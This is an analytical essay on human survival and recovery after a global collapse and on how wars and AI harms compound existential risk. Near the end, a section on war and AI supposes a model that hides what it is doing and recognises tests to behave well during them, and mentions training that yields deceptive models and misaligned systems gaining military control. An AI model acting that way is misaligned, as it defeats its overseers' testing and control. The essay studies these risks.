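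By the time of the interview, Rodriguez put more weight on cooperation. Sociologists find that people seldom loot or fight after hurricanes and tsunamis, and she said trains were running within about two days in the cities hit by atomic bombs. But those cities had the rest of Japan to help them. Survivors of a global collapse could not expect outside help, as she acknowledges in her post, and they might also fight for revenge.

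Radiation threatens the species less than many people assume. Rodriguez starts from a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout on about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land, and scales it down to 7.5% for the roughly 2,500 megatons in today's American and Russian arsenals. Abandoned nuclear reactors could eventually melt down, but large areas, including most of Australia, are far from any reactor.

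### The minimum viable population

The minimum viable population is the smallest group that could be expected to survive and reproduce in the long run. Rodriguez uses a figure of 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. In support of this range, one genetic estimate suggests that the world's roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

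A commenter traced the lower figure to an essay by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson assumed that 100 people would be enough because about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. But those founders already knew how to live without industry. Another commenter objected that biologists usually set the minimum high enough for a population to survive natural disasters and bad luck as well as inbreeding. A group of 100 may have enough genetic diversity and still die in one bad winter. For wild animals, the minimum is often several thousand.

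The total number of survivors also matters less than whether they can find each other. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, neighbouring bands would be about 40 kilometres apart. Groups of 100 would be about 130 kilometres apart. People could walk these distances, and they would tend to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities. Rodriguez therefore thinks some groups would be extremely likely to grow past the minimum, unless fear of disease or attack kept thousands of bands apart for a whole generation. Oceans and mountains would make meeting harder than these distances suggest.

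### The arithmetic of scattered groups

Rodriguez's strongest argument is that many separate groups would all have to fail. Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is

0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0002, or about 0.02%.

If 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03%, so humanity would almost certainly survive even though nearly every group would die out.

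Now add a 5% chance of a shared cause that kills every group, such as an engineered disease that persists in animals or a winter far harsher than the models predict. For the 80 groups, the total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.0502, or 5.02%.

| How 800,000 people are grouped | Chance that each group dies out | Extinction if groups are independent | Extinction with a 5% shared cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
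| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% | 5.02% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% | 48% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% | 21% |

In the first two rows, the shared cause accounts for more than 99% of the risk, so halving its chance would halve the total, while halving each group's own chance of dying out would make no visible difference. The shared cause accounts for less of the risk in the other rows because there are too few groups, or each is too fragile, for the number of groups alone to offer much protection.

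The groups' risks can also be correlated even if no single threat would kill them all. Nobody knows how hard life after a collapse would be, and if we have underestimated the difficulty, we have probably done so for every group. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each of the 80 groups has an 89% risk of dying out, and a 10% chance that each has a 99% risk. The average risk is still 90%, but the chance of extinction rises from 0.02% to about 4.5%, nearly all of it from the case where each group's risk is 99%.

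Rodriguez says that any correlation between groups would make her calculations too optimistic, and notes that groups would share the climate and the psychology of people who have lived through a catastrophe. She still considers independence a fairly robust assumption for 800,000 scattered people. It probably is for earthquakes, droughts and local epidemics, but those dangers could not kill everyone.

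### What the estimates leave out

Rodriguez deliberately excludes extinction after a second catastrophe or after centuries of stagnation, and she also leaves out survival in a permanently terrible society. One commenter found her case against direct extinction fairly persuasive but had always worried more about these slower routes. Her figures therefore cover only part of the existential risk after a collapse, and quoting them as the total misuses them.

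Survivors might also still have weapons of mass destruction. Rodriguez doubts that people who could barely feed themselves could use them, or reach enough scattered groups to kill everyone. The same commenter replied that survivors would probably restore some systems within months or decades, and might regain access to the weapons before they had working laws, treaties or chains of command. A partial collapse could then be more dangerous than a total one, because more of the people and equipment needed to launch an attack would remain.

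This threat would weaken somewhat over time. Half of any supply of tritium, the gas that boosts the yield of most modern warheads, decays about every 12 years, and many stored pathogens would die once their freezers lost power. But frightened governments with old grievances could still have such weapons for a few decades, which is a long time for the threat to last.

Future arsenals raise a further objection. The commenter who thought Rodriguez was too gloomy about the loss of half the population expected most of the extinction risk from war to come from conflicts far beyond today's means. In such a war, states would release millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of engineered disease and billions of drones that hunted survivors even in bunkers. That combination would be a shared cause of death for separate groups of survivors, because the drones would find those that distance protected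 from everything else. States have nothing like this arsenal now, but a long AI arms race could make such a war possible.

### Food without global industry

A collapse could reduce food production even without a nuclear winter, because modern farms depend on manufactured fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and machines. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) models a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure, which could follow cyberattacks or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. It predicts yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat from the relationship between farm inputs and harvests in different parts of the world.

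Yields fell by 15% to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, as farmers rationed their remaining stocks. Once the stocks ran out, yields fell by 35% to 48%. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia lost up to 75% of their yields, while most African countries lost much less because their farmers already use fewer of these inputs.

These losses could kill an enormous number of people, but they wouldn't leave the world without food. About a third of the calories in the world's crops feed animals, so people could make up some of the loss by eating those crops themselves. However, the figures are for yields per hectare and don't account for transport. Grain grown in Iowa couldn't feed people in Cairo without ships to carry it. Farmers would also need time to replace their tractors. When Cuba lost its Soviet supplies, people there spent years breeding oxen to pull ploughs.

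Cities could grow more of their own food than they do today. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks to islands, examined Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of about 90,000 people, in a 2025 paper. They estimated that gardens and parks could feed about a fifth of the residents in a normal climate. Feeding the rest would take about 1,140 hectares of nearby farmland, plus another 110 hectares for biofuel crops. This supports the view that some places could cope, but Palmerston North is small and surrounded by good farmland, and cities like Cairo and Shanghai would find it much harder.

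### Rebuilding industry

Rodriguez told Wiblin that getting back to modern industry might take a couple of thousand years at the longest. Humanity needed far longer the first time, but survivors would know that farming, electricity and engines were possible, and would have machines to take apart and books to read. She recalls that the world has about 120,000 libraries. Paper might rot within years in the humid tropics, but books could last for centuries in dry places, and a working printing press would let people copy them before they fell apart.

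Humanity would probably survive a 2,000-year delay in recovery. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, had been 1 in 100,000 per year, we would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is probably lower. Even at that rate, the risk over 2,000 years would be about 2%.

The estimate of 2,000 years is much less secure. People saw Roman concrete buildings for more than a thousand years without learning to make anything comparable. Small populations can also lose skills, because each generation learns imperfectly from the last and has few people who might improve on what they were taught. Some Polynesian islanders forgot how to build the boats that had brought their ancestors to the islands. But many societies that came across guns soon learned to make their own. Surviving examples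 of a technology help most when people badly want it and already have most of the skills needed to make it.

Industry also needs a large population. Rodriguez estimates that a world that had lost 90% of its people could return to its former numbers in about a century at the growth rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at the rate of a farming society. The longer figure implies growth of about 1% a year, far above the average before industry. At 0.1% a year, still faster than in most of history, recovery would take 2,300 years. The 240-year estimate therefore looks optimistic, though survivors might well beat the historical average because they would have plenty of good land and would know about germs.

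Luke Kemp, the lead author of *Climate Endgame*, is more pessimistic. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, he argues that earlier collapses often did ordinary people less harm than we imagine, and that some farmers were better off without an empire to tax them. He expects a modern collapse to be worse. Past collapses were regional, but the economy is now global. People could once go back to farming or foraging, but most now depend on distant factories and have never grown their own food. Rival warlords, who once fought with swords, could now inherit nuclear weapons.

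Rodriguez replies that the argument about interdependence loses force as a collapse gets deeper. Villages that no longer trade can't bring each other down the way a failed power grid in one country can shut factories in another. This seems right about extinction, but much of Kemp's case still holds. Interdependence could make the fall longer and kill billions on the way, even if scattered villages could then survive. Those villages would still need to trade again before they could make tractors or computers.

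Survivors would also find fuel harder to extract. Britain began to industrialise with coal that miners could reach by hand, but people have since dug up much of the world's easiest coal and oil. In his 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes*, Dartnell suggested that a civilisation might industrialise again without fossil fuels by using water power, charcoal and gas from burning wood, but that this would be very difficult at best. Brazil still makes a good deal of its iron with charcoal, so the chemistry works, but making charcoal takes a lot of forest, and the same land may have to grow food.

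Survivors would still have large coal seams near the surface in places such as Wyoming and eastern Australia, and billions of tonnes of metal already mined and refined. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that leaving easily accessible coal in the ground is partly insurance for a future civilisation that might need it. That coal would be less useful if the survivors lived on a different continent.

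Seeds are easier to save. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, holds more than a million samples. In 2015, scientists withdrew some to replace a collection in Aleppo that the Syrian war had put out of reach. They relied on aircraft and a functioning international organisation, which survivors of a global collapse might not have. Many modern varieties also need fertiliser and pesticides to do well, and seeds from hybrid crops don't reliably grow into copies of the parent plants. Farmers with hardy local varieties might therefore contribute more than the vault in the first decade.

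### Islands as refuges

A refuge is a place where people could survive a catastrophe that killed most others, and might then rebuild. In a 2022 study of island countries, Boyd and Wilson judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most likely to keep feeding their people through a nuclear winter. Several could also close their borders to keep out a pandemic, as American Samoa did in 1918.

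In the scattered-groups calculation, adding an eighty-first village would barely reduce the total risk, because the 80 villages were already very unlikely to all fail from separate causes. But adding an island that would survive half of the shared causes would cut the total risk from about 5% to about 2.5%. A good refuge therefore has to be unlike other places, for example by having its own food, a different climate and no contact with infected people.

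Islands that could feed everyone on them might still lose their industry. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its farms now run on imported diesel. It also imports most of its machinery, medicines and computers. Its five million people could preserve universities, hospitals and a working government, which would be a large advantage over starting from scattered villages, but they couldn't produce everything a modern economy needs.

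Rodriguez worries about a case in which nearly all survivors take refuge in one part of Australia, where a single drought or attack could reach them all. A country with food might also have to turn away desperate migrants or share supplies that would not last. Australia is a close American ally with important military bases, so it might not escape the war.

### Facing the same dangers again

A society could regain its old technology without regaining its better institutions. Survivors might bring back forced labour because they lacked machines, or obey a military ruler because he controlled the grain. Historians disagree about whether the abolition of slavery was a likely result of economic change or depended on particular movements that might have failed. If moral progress depended on luck, a second civilisation might not repeat it. But good values can survive in books and families, and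 free countries have recovered from terrible wars.

A civilisation that recovered well would again be able to destroy itself. Rodriguez's main long-run worry is that humanity could repeatedly recover, fail to get past the dangers of advanced technology, and collapse again, until it eventually fails to recover.

A simple model shows how the risk adds up. Suppose that each time a civilisation reaches today's level, it has a 70% chance of getting through the danger for good, a 20% chance of collapsing, and a 10% chance of going straight to an existential catastrophe. Suppose too that survivors of a collapse rebuild 90% of the time and otherwise never do. These numbers are invented. If X is the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, then

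X = 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9X)

which gives X ≈ 14.6%. Just after a collapse, the figure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 14.6%, or about 23%. Only 10 points of that come from failing to rebuild. The other 13 come from facing the old dangers again, so an estimate that stopped at the first successful recovery would miss more than half of the remaining risk.

Not all of the 13 points can be attributed to the collapse, though, because humanity would have had to get through the same dangers without one. Starting again does the most harm if the first civilisation had already survived the worst of those dangers, or if its successor is less likely to survive them.

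The dangers that returned would almost certainly include AI, since people who had regained today's capabilities could also build advanced AI. They could choose not to, perhaps because they remembered what it had done, but they and their rivals would still be able to build it.

A rebuilt civilisation might also have less time than ours to prepare for dangerous AI. Roughly 80 years separate the first electronic computers from today's most capable AI systems, and researchers spent much of that time finding methods that worked. The basic ideas behind those methods fit in a few books, so they could survive a collapse more easily than chip factories, which need thousands of specialised suppliers. A rebuilt civilisation could therefore take centuries to make good chips, then develop dangerous AI within a decade or two because it already knew the methods.

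## How one catastrophe can make the next more dangerous

Even a war that left most people, factories and governments intact could make the world worse at stopping a pandemic or keeping control of AI. Such a war would be a risk factor, because it would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself.

### How much a risk factor contributes

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord measures a risk factor by how far the total risk would fall without it:

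contribution = P(existential catastrophe | factor at its present level) − P(existential catastrophe | factor at its lowest achievable level)

If the factor is tension between great powers, the first term is the risk we face now, and the second is the risk if China, Russia and the United States got on as well as France and Germany do. The comparison has to be causal, because something can be correlated with risk without contributing to it. For example, bomb shelters are more common in countries that expect a war, but demolishing them wouldn't prevent one.

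Ord puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He guesses that roughly a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 points, so most of the 1.7 points must come from the effect of war, or the fear of it, on other dangers such as AI and engineered diseases.

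Contributions to risk can overlap. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that requires both a war and an untested AI weapon. Removing either one would prevent the disaster, so each contributes one percentage point, even though the total risk is only one point. The tenth that Ord attributes to war may likewise include much of the risk he attributes to AI.

Ord also considers how much worse a factor could become and how much a small change from the factor's present level would alter the risk. A diplomat who can reduce tension only a little should care most about the effect of small changes.

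### Clare's model of great-power conflict

Stephen Clare, who wrote Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* for philanthropic donors, divided the problem into smaller guesses. He describes three routes from rivalry to existential catastrophe:

- Tension damages cooperation, so governments handle other dangers badly even if they never fight.
- A war causes an existential catastrophe directly, through nuclear weapons or something worse.
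- A war combines with another danger, such as a pandemic that strikes weakened survivors or a victor that imposes a permanent dictatorship.

Tension can make governments less willing to agree on rules and more willing to take risks with new weapons. But rivals can still cooperate when tension is high. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Clare adds that rivals may invest more in defences, and that a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once.

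He was so unsure about the overall effect of tension that he left it out of his numerical model. In the model, future weapons account for more than 99% of the risk, partly because of this omission. The Founders Pledge report had found that most of the risk came from either a breakdown in cooperation or emerging technologies such as advanced AI.

For future weapons, Clare compares a century with a great-power war to a century without one:

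| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops a transformative weapon | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Someone deploys it | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| Its use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

To see what these guesses imply, take an 80% chance of development in both cases. Without a war, let the chance of deployment be 20% and the chance of catastrophe after that 3%, which gives a risk of 0.48%. With a war, let them be 50% and 6%, which gives 2.4%. Clare thinks there is about a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers before 2100, so the total risk is

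0.65 × 0.48% + 0.35 × 2.4% ≈ 1.15%.

By Ord's measure, war contributes 1.15% − 0.48%, or about 0.7 percentage points. The rest would remain even if the great powers never fought.

Clare's total for all the routes he modelled is 1% to 2% by 2100. He says this matches Ord's figure nicely, but the agreement is less impressive because his total seems to include disasters in centuries without a war. His ranges are also so wide that the risk for a century with a war is 0.075% using all the lowest values and 17.5% using all the highest. Clare warns that some of his estimates could change tenfold with more research. Several academics he consulted disliked the model because it leaves out feedback, such as new weapons making rivals more afraid of each other.

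He is least convincing on the danger after a war. He estimates that if a great-power war happens, the chance that a second disaster wipes out a weakened humanity is around 1 in 10,000. He relies partly on Rodriguez's survival estimates, which leave out a second catastrophe. He also expects civilisation to recover fairly quickly, and points out that disasters big enough to threaten humanity have been very rare. But that record covers asteroids and natural plagues, not engineered diseases or AI, which a war might make more dangerous. A war could also seriously damage humanity's defences while leaving most people alive.

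### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a clearer way to think about that damage. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is

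p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response then fails, and e is the chance that resilience fails after that.

Suppose each of the three layers fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three then fail together 0.1% of the time. If an earlier war raises each failure rate to 30%, all three fail together 2.7% of the time, or 27 times as often.

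| What the war weakens | Chance that all three layers fail | Compared with no war |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prevention | 0.3% | 3 times |
| Prevention and response | 0.9% | 9 times |
| Prevention, response and resilience | 2.7% | 27 times |

If there is a 20% chance of such a war, the overall risk from this danger is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2.7% = 0.62%. Without the possibility of war, it would be 0.1%. The war therefore adds 0.52 percentage points, more than four fifths of the total, even though the calculation counts no deaths from the war itself.

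Averaging each layer's failure rate separately hides most of this effect. Across worlds with and without a war, each layer fails 14% of the time on average, and multiplying the three averages gives a 0.27% chance that all three fail. The true chance is more than twice as high because the failures tend to occur together, in the worlds that have had a war.

The 30% figure is invented, and nobody has measured how much a great war would weaken these layers. But wars have weakened them before. In September 1918, Philadelphia held a parade to sell war bonds while influenza was already spreading in the city. Some doctors had asked the city to cancel it, but officials went ahead because they didn't want to miss their fundraising target for the war. About 200,000 people came, and more than 12,000 residents died of influenza and pneumonia over the following weeks. The parade can't account for all those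 deaths, since the disease would have spread anyway.

A small disaster can also disable a safeguard against a bigger one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history. In 1977, a bomb exploded at the airport on Gran Canaria, killing nobody but forcing planes to divert to the nearby island of Tenerife. The diverted planes filled the taxiway there, so departing planes had to taxi along the runway. Two jumbo jets collided on the runway in fog, killing 583 people.

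Nuclear weapons can lead to extinction by getting past different layers of defence. In one of the paper's examples, a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and the nuclear winter kills everyone. In another, a conventional war turns nuclear and some people survive the winter, but they never recover and eventually die in a disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. Better warning systems would help prevent the first war, but survivors of the second would also need the means to rebuild.

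Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not model how the layers affect each other. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow the disease but also delay work on a treatment. A catastrophe might strengthen one layer while weakening another, so tripling all three failure rates is a pessimistic assumption.

### A war that interrupts geoengineering

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a scenario in which one catastrophe directly causes another. Governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, perhaps for only a few billion dollars a year. They keep burning fossil fuels, so greenhouse gases continue to build up. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them.

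Particles released into the atmosphere can cool the planet, but a war or pandemic could destroy people's ability to keep releasing them. The planet would then warm by about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate when Baum and colleagues wrote, until it reached the temperature it would have had without the particles. Survivors who had already lost their fuel and fertiliser would have to farm in a climate that changed every few years. They might not know what to plant or have the right seeds, and a few hot days while crops are flowering can ruin a harvest.

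After a nuclear war, soot from burning cities could cool the planet quickly, and temperatures could then rise sharply as the soot and other particles disappeared. Survivors who had adapted their farms to the cold would have to adapt them again within a few years.

Baum and colleagues cannot rule out extinction, but they also think survivors might adapt and rebuild, perhaps stronger than before. They acknowledge that almost nothing is known about how a collapsed society would cope with such rapid warming.

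The scenario requires a huge initial disaster. If many countries ran the spraying programme together, any one of them with enough aircraft and industry could continue it. Baum and colleagues judge that neither world war would have been large enough to stop such a programme, because the United States and other countries kept their industry. A disaster could more easily stop a small coalition from spraying, but other countries could then take over, if only to phase the programme out slowly.

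Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that governments could make a sudden halt much less likely by keeping spare equipment in several places, and that they would have some months to resume before the worst warming. The size of the shock also depends on how much warming the particles offset. If they offset half a degree, stopping would bring back only about half a degree. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, a more recent paper on solar geoengineering (SRM), notes that researchers still disagree about how serious and manageable such a shock would be.

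The fair comparison is with a world that has the same war but no geoengineering. Suppose a war large enough to end the programme has a 1% chance of happening, and the sudden warming raises the chance of an existential catastrophe after such a war from 10% to 20%. Geoengineering then adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. It still lowers total existential risk if it prevents more than that by limiting ordinary climate change. Baum and colleagues think the double catastrophe strengthens the case against geoengineering, but don't claim it is decisive.

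This scenario is a good test of the idea that catastrophes compound, because every step has a physical mechanism. It also shows how many assumptions such an argument may depend on. The scenario requires a large geoengineering programme, continued emissions and a war that ends the capacity to spray almost everywhere for years. No country has deployed this kind of geoengineering at scale.

### The accumulative hypothesis

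A society's defences could also weaken without any single great disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" one, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In the "accumulative" one, many smaller harms from AI wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

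Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life:

1. Personalised propaganda and fake videos make it very hard for people to agree on basic facts.
2. Criminals turn household devices into networks that can attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
3. Democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens constantly, so people trust institutions less and speak less freely.
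4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.
6. Markets crash and riots spread. Disinformation gets in the way of restoring order, and faulty AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications.
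7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The harms in the first four steps build up at the same time. A financial crash that governments could normally contain becomes much harder to handle when citizens don't believe official announcements and the power is out. War comes near the end of this scenario, but it could equally be the trigger, or one of the earlier disruptions that use up society's resilience.

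The scenario doesn't show how much of the collapse is due to the erosion, which weakens it as an argument for the hypothesis. If years of erosion have made society fragile, a fairly modest shock should be enough to bring it down. But the shock in the scenario is a cyberattack that blacks out three continents, which might do terrible damage to a healthy society too.

It also gives little detail about why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that shocks can spread quickly than that their damage will last. World economic output fell by about 3% in 2020 but passed its 2019 level the following year.

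Martin tells a similar story with a milder ending. In it, hackers release an adaptive computer virus that spreads through connected AI systems, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services. The economy collapses and unrest follows, but experts slowly rebuild the damaged systems. Martin sees no obvious path from this kind of decay to an existential catastrophe, except through dangerous weapons spreading to more people. For example, a society too divided to control engineered pathogens could suffer a disaster it would otherwise have prevented.

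### Disempowerment without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slow process that could end in existential catastrophe without any breakdown. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI takes over most of these roles, people lose influence even if every AI system does what its operators ask.

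A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their people. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can do, but automated security forces would remove that limit. People could lose their influence over government without anyone planning it, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Fear of war would make governments especially reluctant to fall behind.

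People could become richer for a while as their share of power shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can no longer afford to live. Measured economic output could keep growing throughout.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to correct the others could shift the burden onto that part. If workers lost their wages, for example, voters could make the government tax AI companies and share out the money. Citizens who once supported the state with their taxes would then depend on it for their income, so it would have more power over them and they would have less over it. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the voters and politicians who were supposed to restrain them.

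People can keep political power after their labour stops being essential. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many countries are afraid to offend them. But pensioners vote in countries where other people still staff the army, the courts and the tax office, and most of those people expect to be old one day. Nobody has tested whether pensioners would keep their power if machines did those jobs too.

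### Telling erosion from ordinary disruption

Societies constantly suffer disruptions and repair the damage. In August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms at an Ohio power company, so its operators didn't realise their lines were failing. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, most for no more than a couple of days. Two years later, Congress passed a law that led to mandatory reliability standards for the grid.

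Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way but expects fragility to grow overall. Whether fragility grows depends on how quickly people repair the damage. For example, a society might start with a resilience score of 100, lose 10 points in each disruption, and collapse if its score falls below 40. If people repair half of the unrepaired damage before each new disruption, the score never falls below 80, and the society survives however many disruptions there are. If they repair only a tenth, the society collapses at the ninth disruption.

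The accumulative hypothesis therefore requires evidence that repair is too slow or is getting slower, not just a long list of harms from AI. Repair could slow down because it depends on things that AI might damage, such as public trust and a government that can pass laws. But AI could also speed up repair by finding software faults or helping engineers restart a power grid.

Recovery time would be a better measure than the number of incidents, which will probably rise simply because people use AI more. Researchers could compare how long it takes to recover from blackouts, bank failures or cyberattacks of similar size over many years. If several sectors take longer and longer to recover, and some of the damage remains each time, that looks like erosion. Even a lot of trouble caused by AI looks like ordinary disruption if recovery stays as quick as before.

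Ecologists have had some success finding early warning signs of tipping points. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake to change its food web, and found warning signs more than a year before the change was complete. Societies are harder to study because large shocks are rare and no two are alike. Kasirzadeh treats the search for reliable early warnings as an open problem. A sudden war could also push a society past its limit without any slow decline beforehand.

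Recovery time would be a poor guide to gradual disempowerment. AI systems that run the power grid might fix every blackout within minutes while people lose the ability to decide how the electricity is used. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. Possible signs include the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, whether people can still understand the law, and whether voting still changes what governments do. Another is workers' share of national income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. A fall would be a warning sign but not proof of disempowerment, since people might keep their influence through votes or ownership.

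A more direct test is whether people can still take a decision back from an AI system. Suppose a parliament votes to remove AI from decisions about welfare payments. Officials might do it within a year, or they might find that no one knows how to run the service without AI. Difficulty alone is weak evidence that humanity has been disempowered, because banks also struggle to replace decades-old software. The evidence would be much stronger if large majorities repeatedly voted for such changes and accepted the drawbacks, but the changes still didn't happen.

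## How war could lead to loss of control over AI

A war that left most of the world unharmed could still lead to an existential catastrophe if it made governments build or use AI in ways that nobody could later undo. Suppose a war kills a million people and also raises the chance that AI eventually kills everyone from 2% to 4%. The added risk amounts to about 160 million expected deaths, 160 times the war's own toll. These invented figures show why the size of a war is a poor guide to this kind of danger.

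The Manhattan Project shows that a wartime rush to build a weapon can continue after the reason for it is gone. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet as far as historians know, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project on moral grounds.

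### Haste, secrecy and mistrust

Competition gives developers less time for testing. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, such as a tendency to hide what it is doing, and each month of testing has a 30% chance of revealing it. The chance of missing the fault would be 12% after six months of testing and 49% after two. A government that cut testing from six months to two to keep up with an enemy would therefore be about four times as likely to miss the fault. The extra months would help less if the model could recognise tests and behave well during them.

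War also gives governments a reason to keep outsiders away from AI projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder to have a robust public debate about the risks. During the Manhattan Project, a few physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it would not, but hardly anyone outside the project could have caught a mistake.

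Countries at war also stop sharing safety information with their enemies. In peacetime, a company that discovered its training method produced deceptive models would have good reason to warn foreign rivals, since an accident anywhere could hurt everyone. In a war, its government might forbid the warning because it would reveal how advanced the company was, and the enemy might dismiss it as a trick. Arms control suffers too. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

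Finally, armed forces could give an AI system things that few companies could, including weapons, secure networks and the authority to issue orders. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would otherwise have to acquire these itself. RAND's team thought an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction, including control of physical systems. Commanders might give an AI that control if waiting for a person to approve each action meant losing battles.

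### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known mathematical model of the trade-off between speed and safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team randomly receives a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

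Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

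s = μ / (en)

with s staying at 1 if the formula gives more than that. Adding teams lowers safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose from its own carelessness.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

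In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The next table applies the formulas for all three versions to μ = 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by abandoning every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no capabilities are known | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
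| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge usually increase the danger. But if enmity is low and precautions slow teams down a lot, the race is safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 6, e = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

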